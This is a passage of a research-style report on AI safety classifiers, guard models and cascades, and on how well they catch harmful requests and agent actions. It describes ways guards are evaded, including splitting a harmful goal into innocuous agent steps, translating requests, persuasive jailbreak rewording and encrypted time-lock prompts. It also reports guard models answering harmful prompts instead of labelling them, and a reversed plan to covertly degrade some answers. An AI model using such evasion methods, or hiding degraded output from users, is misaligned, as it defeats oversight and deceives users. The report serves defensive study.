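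The researchers repaired the guards without retraining them. They used 300 cases in which refusal wording had changed a verdict, along with ordinary examples, to find the internal components most responsible for the error, then switched those components off permanently. Across seven guards, the average failure rate on WildGuard's test set fell from 16.39% to 3.44%, while the average F1 for ordinary replies fell by only 0.3 points. On a second test set, failures fell from 20.35% to 4.14%. The repair was least effective on the two GuardReasoner models, which still failed on 11.7% and 8.5% of WildGuard's harmful replies.

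Real models can also decline part of a request and then answer some of it anyway. In the running example, a model might refuse to write an exploit but describe the flaw in enough detail for a skilled attacker to write one. The refusal would make a guard with this weakness more likely to pass the reply.

### The whole conversation

The main model can usually read the whole conversation, but it may not use the earlier messages well. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, because parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For instance, ChatGPT might respond correctly when a user first mentions suicide, but give an answer that goes against its safeguards many messages later.

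A check that reads one message at a time can miss a worrying pattern across a conversation. OpenAI notes that a message can seem harmless by itself and still be part of such a pattern. A question about when a building is empty sounds routine, but not if 20 messages earlier the user threatened someone who works there.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training the model to use such earlier signs. In long test conversations, the training raised the rate of safe responses by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. The announcement gives no starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The tests used deliberately difficult conversations, which are much rarer in ordinary use.

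### The steps of an agent's work

Agents make the problem harder because they take actions as well as generate text. An agent may open files, run programs and send data over dozens of steps, and many systems check each step separately.

Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHazard*, built 2,653 test tasks in which a harmful goal is divided into steps that look like normal work. They gave four guard models the first step of each task, then the first two, and so on up to the full description. This is the share of tasks that each guard flagged:

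| Guard model | First step | First two steps | First three steps | Full task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.1% | 11.6% | 22.0% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 2.3% | 5.3% | 11.5% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 1.4% | 3.6% | 9.5% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.9% | 3.5% | 10.3% | 16.2% |

The first column is so low because a check that reads only one step can't always distinguish a theft from routine work. Suppose an agent reads a folder of customer records, compresses it and uploads the result to an outside server. Companies do this every night to make backups, but if the server belongs to a thief, the same three steps are a data theft. When each step looks the same as it does in the backup, a check that reads only one step must give the same verdict in both cases, so it either misses the theft or interrupts every backup.

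Neither changing the threshold nor using a more accurate model can fix this, because the step doesn't contain the information that separates the two cases. A per-step check that gives the upload a low score may even be perfectly calibrated, since almost all such uploads are harmless.

The last column shows that the guards missed at least 73% of the harmful tasks even when they had the complete task description. The three Qwen guards performed almost identically on full tasks despite their different sizes, so the researchers suspect that the training data is the problem. These guards learned mainly from single prompts and replies, and may never have learned to recognize when several innocent steps add up to a harmful plan.

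The guards read only the instructions, so a check that could also read the agent's actions and their results might do better. All the tasks were harmful, so the test can't measure how many legitimate tasks a stricter guard would interrupt.

The researchers also ran the tasks on real agents and had another AI model judge the records. With one model running in the agent framework OpenClaw, the judge found harmful behavior in 30% of tasks after the first step and in 68% after the third. The researchers gave the judge the attacker's objective, which no deployed check has. Still, much of the harm appeared after a check on the first step would have given its verdict.

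### Training one guard on several formats

An operator could use a different guard for each format, but specialized guards often fail on other formats. PolicyGuard, which detects when an agent breaks a stated policy, has an F1 of 87.6 on a test of that task but only 7.1 on ATBench, a test of unsafe agent behavior. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) instead trained a single small guard to recognize the same danger in different formats.

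They started with 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and prepared each one in up to five versions: a prompt, a reply, a conversation, a record of one agent's work and a record of several agents working together. They took the prompts and replies from the original data where possible and used an AI model to write the rest. They then fine-tuned the smallest Qwen3Guard, which has 0.6 billion parameters, on these versions.

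The training minimizes the sum of three penalties:

L = L_class + α × L_match + L_conf

The first, L_class, is the usual penalty for a wrong label. The second makes the guard represent versions of the same case in similar ways. The guard turns each text i into a list of numbers, z_i, and the product z_i · z_j is larger when two texts have similar lists. For text i and another version p of the same case, the penalty is:

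−log [ exp(z_i · z_p / τ) / Σ_a exp(z_i · z_a / τ) ]

The sum covers the texts that the guard compares with i, including those from other cases. The penalty is small when i is much more similar to p than to the other texts. The constant τ controls how sharply the penalty responds to differences in similarity, and the weight α determines how much the penalty counts. A harmful prompt and a safe refusal of it can belong to the same case, so the method matches only versions that have the same label.

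The third penalty concerns confidence. Let c be the guard's confidence in its verdict on one version, and r the average probability it gives the correct label on the other matching versions. Then the penalty is:

λ_over × max(0, c − r − δ₊)² + λ_under × max(0, r − c − δ₋)²

Suppose the guard is 95% confident about an agent record but assigns the correct label only 60% confidence on average across the other versions. The first term penalizes this overconfidence. The small margins δ₊ and δ₋ allow minor differences. The researchers set λ_over higher than λ_under because an overconfident mistake can let harm through automatically, while an underconfident verdict usually sends the case to a person or a stronger model.

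They tested the result on three benchmarks whose formats or policies differed from the training data. Calibration error is in percentage points:

| Benchmark | F1 before | F1 after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench (agent records) | 9.8 | 66.4 | 49.2 | 7.9 |
| PolicyGuardBench (stated policies) | 4.3 | 64.8 | 41.4 | 10.0 |
| DynaBench (user-written policies) | 56.7 | 74.9 | 39.5 | 5.9 |

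On average, F1 rose by 45.12 points and calibration error fell by 35.41 points. On ordinary prompts and replies, the guard's average F1 fell by only 0.35 points. Training without the matching penalty lowered average F1 on the three new benchmarks by 20.5 points. Leaving out the confidence penalty barely changed F1 but raised calibration error by 18 to 28 points.

Better calibration helps operators who let a guard decide only the cases it is confident about. With the confidence penalty, the guard could decide 73% to 78% of the cases in the three benchmarks by itself, compared with 34% to 42% without it.

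The gains are large partly because the original guard did poorly on these tasks. Scores in the mid-60s are not high, since a guard that flags everything gets an F1 of about 67 on a test where half the cases are harmful. Specialized guards did better on their own benchmarks, with AgentDoG scoring 71.1 on agent records and PolicyGuard 87.6 on stated policies. The F1 scores measure each format separately, so they are only indirect evidence that the guard would give the same verdict on two versions of one case.

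Pham and colleagues caution that their synthetic agent records may be simpler than real ones, and they don't claim the guard can handle kinds of danger missing from its training data. Their method also can't supply missing context. If a guard receives only the upload step from the earlier example, it still can't determine who owns the server.

### Several conversations from one account

Even a check that reads a whole conversation misses a pattern spread over several conversations. In May 2026 OpenAI introduced safety summaries in ChatGPT to address this. A model trained for safety reasoning writes short factual notes about earlier conversations that raised a serious concern. The system keeps the notes for a limited time and shows them to the main model only when they are relevant to a serious concern.

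With GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, the rate of safe responses rose by 52% for harm to others and 39% for suicide and self-harm in tests that spanned several conversations. OpenAI also rated the notes in more than 4,000 evaluations, where they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. A mistake in a note could affect how the model treats a user in later conversations. In ordinary chats, users showed no meaningful preference between responses with and without the notes.

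The summaries covered only self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI said it might explore biology and cybersecurity later. By September, OpenAI had made its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-6 Astra better at using context across conversations, though it did not report a separate measurement of this change. For conversations about self-harm and violence, OpenAI also tests Astra with "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from different conversations. Astra improved significantly on all of these tests, in which usually no single message reveals what the user intends.

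Checks across conversations need stored records, and some customers don't allow their provider to keep any. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company's existing checks for these customers judge each interaction separately. If two accounts sent the same series of requests to the same model, the provider could check the whole series only for the account with stored records.

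In August, OpenAI began testing its proposed solution, Private Safety Processing, with a few customers. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions, while the content stays on the customer's infrastructure or in storage encrypted with keys the customer controls. If the systems find a problem, OpenAI receives the type of activity and its severity but not the text. This protects confidential work, but OpenAI's staff can't read the conversations to check whether an alert is a false alarm unless the customer chooses to share them.

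## Why a classifier and the model it guards judge the same request differently

A classifier and the main model can disagree about the same conversation, even when they follow the same policy, because developers build them for different jobs. A classifier has to check a lot of traffic quickly and cheaply, so it is usually much smaller than the main model. Developers train it only to give the right label, whereas they train the main model to help people and, in some cases, to refuse. The main model can also answer part of a request and leave out the rest, so it doesn't always have to decide whether the whole request is harmful.

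A classifier might block the running example, "find the security flaws in this code", because it resembles requests from attackers, even though the model would have listed the flaws and how to fix them. The user loses a safe and useful answer. The opposite disagreement is more dangerous. If someone asks for a working exploit in a language the classifier handles poorly, the classifier may pass the request and the model may help.

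### The gap in ability

A large model can usually read more languages and encodings (systematic ways of rewriting text, such as Morse code) than a small filter, and it also recognizes more allusions. If a prompt only hints at a dangerous subject, a filter that misses the hint will not flag the prompt.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, measured how changing only the language of a request affects guards' judgments. They took 1,220 labeled steps from the work of AI agents and translated the user's instruction into five languages, leaving the agent's earlier work, its next action and the correct label unchanged. They ran 19 guards on the English and translated versions, though they left out Swahili and Amharic for some guards. As a control, they changed only the spacing in the English instructions.

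Among the nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, translation into French changed 1.5 percentage points more verdicts than the spacing control did. For Amharic, which has much less text available for training, the figure was 4.4 points. The effect on errors varied from guard to guard. These are some of the changes for Amharic, in percentage points:

| Guard | Change in attacks caught | Change in harmless steps blocked |
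|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 9B | −7.4 | −1.4 |
| Safiron 8B | −3.1 | −0.6 |
| ShieldAgent 7B | +1.7 | −3.8 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.0 | +2.8 |
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | +1.7 | +5.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Across all five languages, the only guards that caught fewer attacks by a statistically significant margin had fewer than 10 billion parameters. Open guards with 12 to 30 billion parameters mostly blocked more harmless steps instead.

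Gemini gave the same verdicts when the researchers removed the request, so it was apparently judging the agent's action without using the request. Its stability is therefore not good evidence that it reads Amharic well. The smaller guards may have been reacting to a mix of languages rather than simply misreading the request, because the extra changes fell on steps where the agent's notes repeated the request in English.

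Guards can also fail on English prompts that differ from their training data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten open guard models on 1,445 prompts. The most accurate, Qwen3Guard 8B, correctly classified 91.0% of the prompts from public collections but only 33.8% of 145 new ones, many of which presented a harmful request as business or research. Most of its errors on the new prompts were failures to flag harmful requests, since 135 of those prompts were harmful. Young suspects that some guards had been trained on the public prompts.

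Two of the guards, Nemotron Safety 8B and Granite Guardian 5B, sometimes answered a harmful prompt instead of labeling it. A guard model is a language model, and training it to label text apparently doesn't always remove its tendency to answer prompts.

Standard benchmarks may hide much of the gap in ability. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained a classifier with only 395 million parameters that reads at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). Its average F1 of 82.9 was slightly higher than those of two larger guards that write out their reasoning first (82.1 and 82.5). Na also trained one model with and without written reasoning on the same data, and both versions scored about 81.4.

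Na suggests that either the benchmarks are too easy for reasoning to help or guards don't need to reason. Young found that a guard can score high on familiar prompts and very low on new ones, which makes the first explanation more plausible. Na compared the small classifier only with other guards, so the result doesn't show that the classifier can interpret disguised requests as well as a leading model can.

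### A precedent from network security

Computer security had a similar problem long before language models. In *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, Ptacek and Newsham (1998) studied intrusion detection systems, which monitor copies of network traffic for signs of an attack. To work out what a series of packets (small units of traffic) will do, the monitor has to predict how the receiving computer will interpret them.

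A monitor's prediction of what a computer will read can be wrong if the monitor has no information about the computer's operating system. For example, a packet may carry an incorrect checksum, a number used to detect damaged data. Most operating systems of the time discarded such packets, but some older ones might accept them.

Ptacek and Newsham described two ways to exploit differences between how a network monitor and the computer it protects handle the same traffic. In an insertion attack, the monitor accepts a packet that the computer rejects, and the extra data keeps the monitor from recognizing the attack. In an evasion attack, the computer accepts data that the monitor misses. Both attacks worked against all four popular commercial products they tested.

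More computing power would not have stopped network monitors from interpreting traffic differently from the computers they protected, because the monitors lacked information about those computers. For example, a computer that runs out of memory will discard packets, and a monitor cannot detect this from the packets themselves. Similarly, a larger classifier might read more languages and still interpret a prompt differently from the main model. The problem may be harder for AI, because network software follows written standards that engineers can compare, while nobody has a complete specification of how a language model interprets text.

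### A theorem about filters weaker than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that for some models no fast filter can close this gap. One of the researchers is Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who has won the Turing Award. Their main theorem concerns filters that read only the prompt, and it makes these assumptions:

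- The filter runs much faster than the model and can't use the model's weights, though its developers may train it by sending the model test prompts.
- There is a varied source of harmless prompts, and the filter must pass nearly all of them.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can create quickly but that take a long series of steps to solve, even with many computers working at once.

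The theorem states that, for any such source of harmless prompts, there is a model and a way of writing prompts that get harmful output from it and that no filter running much faster than the model can distinguish from the harmless ones.

The proof uses a puzzle based on repeated squaring. Start with a number r, square it t times, and after each squaring keep only the remainder from dividing by n. The solution is:

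r^(2^t) mod n

Here "mod n" means the remainder after division by n, which is the product of two secret prime numbers, p and q. Someone who knows the primes can take a shortcut: compute e = 2^t mod (p − 1)(q − 1), then r^e mod n, which gives the same answer. With p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, the slow method takes ten squarings to reach 16. The shortcut gives e = 1,024 mod 60 = 4, and 2^4 is also 16. Real puzzles use primes so large that nobody is known to be able to recover them from n in a reasonable time.

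In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request with the puzzle's solution as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like a string of random bits. Language models use random numbers to choose among likely next words, so the attacker can generate a prompt using these bits instead. The resulting prompt reads like any other harmless prompt from the same source.

The researchers then construct a model that recovers the bits from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. A fast filter runs too briefly to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it can't distinguish the bits from truly random ones.

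No ordinary model is designed to do this, and the researchers acknowledge that their model's behavior may be contrived. But they argue that an outside filter should work for every model, and that security weaknesses that once looked artificial have later caused real damage. They cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in programs on the Ethereum network. This is a good argument for a regulator who must trust a filter around a model they can't inspect, but it is less relevant to a company that filters a model it trained itself.

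The theorem also gives no miss rate for any real product. The conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), adds small experiments in which Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of 1,097 public jailbreak prompts and Google's ShieldGemma 2B let through 79%. These rates don't test the theorem, because a better-trained filter of the same size might have caught many of the prompts these filters missed.

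In a separate theorem about checks on replies, Ball and colleagues proved that even a filter that runs longer than the model can't always recognize a harmful reply. The theorem applies when harm is very hard to determine. Their example is a complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. The theorem gives no reason to expect an output classifier to miss readable instructions for making a weapon.

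Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) concludes that attackers will apparently always find a way through. The proof, by Ball and colleagues, shows only that some models defeat any fast outside filter. They conclude that developers must devote at least as much to safety as to capability, but this also goes beyond the proof, which doesn't cover checks that read the model's internal activations. Such checks can run with little extra computation because they reuse what the model has already computed.

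A related proof shows that no fixed set of guardrails can withstand every prompt an adaptive attacker might try. The US standards agency NIST draws a more modest lesson from it, recommending that developers keep monitoring and updating their safeguards.

### Recognizing harm without refusing it

A model's activations can contain evidence that a request is harmful even when the model helps with it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, using three open models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They recorded activations at the end of the user's request and again after the chat markers that signal the end of the user's turn.

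At the end of the request, a model's activations grouped mainly by harm, so harmful requests that it would wrongly accept looked similar to harmful requests that it would refuse. After the markers, the activations grouped mainly by refusal, and the wrongly accepted requests looked more like harmless requests that the model would accept. Removing the markers reduced Llama 3's refusal rate on harmful requests from 96.0% to 58.9%.

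The researchers tested whether the models use these signals by changing the activations directly. They calculated a "harmfulness direction" by subtracting the average activations for harmless requests from those for harmful ones, and a "refusal direction" in the same way from refused and accepted requests. Adding either direction to the activations for a harmless request could make a model refuse it.

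In a second test, the researchers asked the models whether a request could cause harm and had them answer "Certainly" for yes or "No" for no. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests changed answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". The refusal direction therefore seems to produce refusals without changing how the model assesses the request.

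This helps explain why some jailbreaks work. Several types weakened the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal often remained high, but persuasive rewording sometimes lowered the harmfulness signal as well.

Zhao and colleagues turned the harmfulness signal into a classifier called Latent Guard and compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate guard model with 8 billion parameters. They used requests that the main model had handled wrongly. Each cell shows the percentage that Llama Guard 3 classified correctly, followed by the percentage for Latent Guard:

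| Requests the main model got wrong | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks with computer-optimized suffixes | 100.0 / 100.0 | 99.2 / 91.0 | 97.8 / 100.0 |
| Jailbreaks with persuasive rewording | 0.0 / 41.6 | 6.8 / 65.0 | 17.8 / 75.0 |
| Jailbreaks with prompt templates | 76.0 / 100.0 | 50.0 / 100.0 | 91.4 / 53.5 |
| Harmful requests accepted without a jailbreak | 45.5 / 93.9 | 37.3 / 59.3 | 59.4 / 54.6 |
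| Harmless requests refused | 84.4 / 100.0 | 50.0 / 78.5 | 50.0 / 91.6 |

Llama Guard 3 was a useful second check against suffix attacks, catching nearly all of those that had defeated the models, but it caught few of the persuasive attacks that had done so. Some of its misses may reflect a different list of harms. Latent Guard usually did better than Llama Guard 3, but it did much worse on templates with Qwen2.

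The harmfulness signal also barely changed when the researchers fine-tuned a model to accept harmful requests. They tested only a narrow kind of fine-tuning on fairly small, older models, so the signal may be less stable in other models or under other kinds of fine-tuning.

HERALD, a method introduced in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026), uses activations from all of the model's layers, the successive stages in which it processes text. It finds a direction in each layer that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, then measures how closely each new prompt's activations match that direction. The match tends to rise steadily from the early layers to the late ones for harmful prompts and to stay flat or waver for harmless ones. A classifier with 288 parameters judges the prompt from seven features of this curve, such as how steadily it rises and where the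 rise begins.

Mohammad and Bayazıt compared HERALD with four guard models, which they don't name. Running on the open model OLMo2 7B, HERALD scored an F1 of 98.4 on a set of jailbreaks, while the best guard scored 96.9. The best guard scored higher on ToxicChat (78.9 to 74.6) and OpenAI Moderation (81.5 to 73.1). They suggest that the steady rise doesn't appear in those two sets because the harm in them is often implicit or depends on context.

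They also write that HERALD beats all four guards on jailbreaks with every model they tried, but their results show this only for OLMo2. With the other three models, it scored between 92.1 and 95.8, below the two best guards. Following the signal through all the layers adds only a little, since using the last layer alone scored 96.3 on the same jailbreaks with OLMo2.

HERALD reads the last token of the input. If that token comes after the chat markers, where Zhao and colleagues mainly found the refusal signal, HERALD may partly be detecting whether the model is about to refuse. It would then add less protection beyond the model's trained refusals than its scores suggest.

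### Judging the answer instead of the request

OpenAI used to train its models to choose between complying and refusing based mainly on the user's apparent intent. This made small differences in wording matter too much. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two prompts that asked OpenAI's o3 model for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material. The model answered one in full and refused the other.

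OpenAI's replacement, safe completions, judges whether the reply is safe. The model learns to answer fully, to give only general guidance, or to decline with a reason and alternatives. During reinforcement learning, each reply receives a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and its reward is:

r = h × s

Suppose a user asks for an exploit for a particular flaw. With invented scores, the rewards might be:

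| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working exploit | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| A bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| A general explanation of the flaw and how to fix it | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

A reply that provides the exploit gets no reward, however useful it is, and a bare refusal gets little. The model therefore learns to give the most helpful reply that is still safe. Minor violations get intermediate safety scores, so they reduce the reward less than serious ones do.

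OpenAI tested the method by training two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. It also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which used safe completions but differed from o3 in many other ways. Human reviewers compared replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior, without seeing OpenAI's policy:

| Model | Replies rated safe | Judged more helpful than its counterpart |
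|---|---|---|
| Test model with refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Test model with safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The controlled comparison is the better evidence for the method, and it shows a large gain in helpfulness with roughly equal safety. On 620 prompts about biological risks, the test model with safe completions was again about as safe as its counterpart and more helpful. On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT, automated graders rated the test model safer on dual-use requests but slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit behavior. Yuan and colleagues think those extra failures were probably less severe.

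Safe completions create a new mismatch with classifiers that still judge requests. The model judges its reply instead, so the two can disagree even when both are right. In the automated evaluation, one grader labeled each prompt as benign, dual-use or malicious without considering the reply. On the malicious prompts, safe replies from the test model with safe completions scored more than a point higher for helpfulness, on a four-point scale, than those from the refusal-trained version. An input classifier using the same labels would block these prompts, so users would not receive the more helpful replies.

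A request can also look harmless when a detailed answer would be dangerous. An input classifier will pass it, which leaves the model to decide how much detail is safe. If the model includes too much, only a check that reads the reply can stop the reply. Guards trained on safe replies that were mostly refusals may struggle to tell when a reply is too detailed, because their training included few examples of dangerous topics discussed at a safe level of detail.

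OpenAI's policy for safe completions still requires the model to judge the request, and to refuse when a user clearly states an intention to cause harm, even if the information would otherwise be acceptable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is better than GPT-5.6 Sol both at answering unsafe requests safely and at avoiding needless refusals, but gives no rates.

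*ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the boundary between refusing and answering where it is, but makes refusals more useful by adding explanations and constructive alternatives. This should cause fewer disagreements with a request classifier than safe completions do, but users get fewer partial answers.

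## When one verdict decides which check or model comes next

Two checks can only disagree about a request if both run. Running the most accurate check on all traffic is expensive, so developers often let one verdict decide whether the next check runs or which model will answer. The order of the checks then matters, because if a small classifier labels a harmful request safe, a much better classifier behind it never receives the request and can't block it.

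### The arithmetic of a cascade

Because the second stage of a cascade judges only what the first stage escalates, the cascade's recall (the share of harmful requests it catches) is a product:

cascade recall = first stage's recall × second stage's recall on the requests it receives

Suppose 100 of every million requests are harmful. The first stage has a recall of 0.95, so it escalates 95 of them to the second stage and allows the other 5. The second stage has a recall of 0.90 on what it receives, so on average it blocks 85.5 of the 95 and allows 9.5. The cascade's recall is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, lower than that of either stage. Even a perfect second stage would raise the cascade's recall only to 0.95, because the 5 requests that the first stage allows never reach it.

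When either of two checks can block a request, an attacker has to get past both. In a cascade, the attacker only has to get past one stage, although the main model may still refuse.

A cascade catches more harmful requests when its two stages miss the same ones, although developers usually want checks that fail on different requests. Suppose the second stage would catch 90 of the 100 harmful requests if it read them all. If its 10 misses include the 5 that the first stage misses, the cascade still catches 90, because the first stage passes on everything the second would catch. If the two stages miss entirely different requests, the cascade catches only 85. The ideal first stage therefore flags everything the second stage would flag, and it can flag many other requests too.

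### A first stage that flags too much

A flag from the first stage triggers a second check rather than a refusal, so a false alarm uses some extra computing but doesn't frustrate the user. Under the earlier rule for choosing thresholds, such a minor mistake justifies a very low threshold.

Anthropic tested this design in January 2026 with two exchange classifiers. The first stage was an internal model about a third as large and expensive as the second, which was a fine-tuned version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in its own collections.

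About 10% of traffic went on to the second stage, and the cascade refused 0.036% of live traffic. In a million exchanges, that is roughly 100,000 escalations and 360 refusals, so the second stage overruled the first in more than 99% of escalated exchanges. The system is designed to work this way, though such frequent disagreement would be alarming if either check could refuse a user on its own.

If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the first uses about 0.33 units on every exchange, and the second adds an average of 0.10 because it runs on a tenth of them. The first stage therefore accounts for about 77% of the total. Doubling the share of escalated traffic to 20% would raise the total by only about 23%, so a cautious first stage adds fairly little compute.

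The new system cost 5.4 times less to run than Anthropic's earlier single exchange classifier, but the cascade produced only part of that saving. The updated second-stage classifier alone would have cut the cost by a factor of 3, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade, somewhat less than the 2.3 in the simple estimate above.

Paid red-teamers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, which matched the single classifier's rate. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 21 per million queries, so the test can't rule out that the low-compute first stage made the system noticeably weaker. Anthropic had also changed the questions and the payments for testers, which makes the two rates harder to compare.

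No attack found in the paid program got the model to answer every target question in as much detail as an unguarded model would. Expert testers outside the program did find universal jailbreaks, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic chose the first stage's low threshold using attacks it already knew about, so the threshold may not help much against new techniques like these. Anthropic has since replaced the first stage with an activation probe, which takes almost no compute to run.

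### Detecting a topic before judging the content

Unlike Anthropic's first stage, which looks for jailbreak attempts, OpenAI's first stage only detects whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. A second stage, the safety reasoner, then judges whether the content is harmful.

A topic is usually easier to recognize than an intention. The request "Find the security flaws in this code" is about security whether a programmer or an intruder sends it, so OpenAI's first stage can escalate it without determining the sender's intention. But the second stage must then check a great deal of harmless security and biology work. The first stage can also fail when an attacker disguises the topic, for example with coded language.

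OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes one way to make such failures rarer. For the two more capable models in the family, Sol and Terra, OpenAI runs an updated version of its earlier topic classifier alongside new classifiers that read the model's activations. A flag from any of them sends the conversation to the reasoner, so a disguise has to work on all of them to prevent escalation. Luna, the smallest model, has only the updated classifier.

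The card gives these recall figures for the whole cascade:

| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 94.8% | 80.6% |
| Prompts | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| Replies | 89.7% | 79.8% |

OpenAI deliberately made the test difficult, using borderline cases from real traffic, conversations supplied by its investigators, and synthetic examples of behavior it hadn't yet seen. So the cascade probably catches a larger share of more obvious requests.

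Neither stage's recall can exceed 100%, so each must have caught at least 80.6% of the harmful cybersecurity cases it received. The combined recall doesn't show which stage missed the other 19.4%. This matters for fixing the system, because training the reasoner further wouldn't help with conversations that the topic classifiers never escalate.

Recall is also hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, because a system that blocked everything would score 100%. OpenAI reports that its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for previous models, and acknowledges that they can hinder harmless users.

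OpenAI kept the same two-stage design for GPT-6 Astra in September. The biosecurity group SecureBio tested Astra with its safeguards and found that it refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. These figures reflect both the model's own refusals and blocks by other checks.

SecureBio measured 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, far below the 94.8% that OpenAI measured for its biology monitors, even though SecureBio's figure also includes an additional layer. The two organizations may have chosen cases of different difficulty, or they may disagree about which requests a system should refuse.

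### Falling back to a weaker model

An early verdict can also decide which model answers. For example, flagged requests to Fable 5 fall back to Opus 4.8, though by August Anthropic was sending flagged biology requests to the newer Opus 5 instead.

Fallback mainly helps honest users. Fable 5's wide safety margin means many flagged requests are harmless, and a refusal would leave the people who sent them without an answer. The weaker model's answer may be good enough, as it was for the IBM architect whose security audit went to Opus 4.8.

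Falling back to a weaker model is less useful to specialists who need the stronger one. Anthropic tells users of Fable 5 and 5.1 to expect high fallback rates in cybersecurity, and doesn't recommend either model for professional biology research or drug development. OpenAI leaves more of the choice to users, who can retry a prompt on a less capable model in ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex.

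Sending flagged requests to a second model assumes that its help is tolerable even when the classifier was right. Anthropic justifies using Opus 5 by saying that it is less capable than Fable 5 at biology and so can't help a malicious user as much. The protection is therefore only as large as the difference in ability between the two models on the task in question.

For some tasks, switching to the fallback model makes no difference. Opus 4.8, the fallback model, was among the weaker models that could identify the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report. Every model that Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of those vulnerabilities. Rerouting those requests to Opus 4.8 could therefore have produced the same results.

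Fallback is best suited to dangers that depend on exceptional ability, such as finding flaws that no other model can find. If a weaker model can also assist with the harm, the fallback model needs adequate refusals and classifiers of its own. A developer also has to reconsider the arrangement whenever it upgrades the fallback model, because the upgrade may remove the difference in ability that made fallback safe.

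Fallback makes test results harder to interpret as well. If a share f of the tasks goes to the second model, the measured score is:

score = (1 − f) × main model's score + f × fallback model's score

As an invented example, suppose the main model scores 80 on the tasks it answers and the fallback model scores 50 on the tasks it receives. If f, the share of tasks sent to the fallback model, rises from 5% to 35%, the system's measured score falls from 78.5 to 69.5, although neither model has become less capable.

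Something like this may have happened when Fable 5 returned in July with a stricter classifier. Geeky Gadgets' *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks* reports that the model's score on the Apex Sway benchmark was about 10 points lower than in June, and cautions that some of the answers may have come from Opus 4.8. The article doesn't give the share of tasks that fell back to Opus 4.8, so the cause of the drop is uncertain.

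The combined score is a fair measure of what customers receive. It is less suitable for estimating risk, because an attacker who gets past the classifier can use the main model's full ability.

### Downgrades that users couldn't see

Testers can correct for fallback if they know which model gave each answer. Anthropic's original plan for one category of requests would have made this impossible. On page 13 of the system card for Fable 5, released on June 9, 2026, Anthropic wrote that the model would give subtly worse answers to prompts that seemed to be "targeting frontier LLM development", without telling the user. Understanding AI inferred that Anthropic was worried about rivals, especially in China, using Claude to build competing models.

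The policy drew immediate, hostile criticism. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called it "appalling", and Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, also condemned it. Critics worried that academics could no longer measure the model's ability or use it for AI research in the public interest. Others argued that the secrecy would make every Anthropic release harder to trust.

Anthropic reversed the decision the next evening. It apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said that these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests already did. Programmers using Anthropic's API (its interface for other software) would also receive a reason when the system flagged a request. The developer and blogger Simon Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop this category of restrictions entirely.

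Hiding a downgrade may improve security, because a visible notice shows attackers that a particular wording triggered a check, which helps them look for one that doesn't. But if the classifier flags an honest user's question by mistake, the user gets a worse answer and has no reason to doubt it. Fable 5's visible safeguards were already flagging obviously harmless questions that week, so hidden errors would probably have been common.

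### Verified identity as evidence

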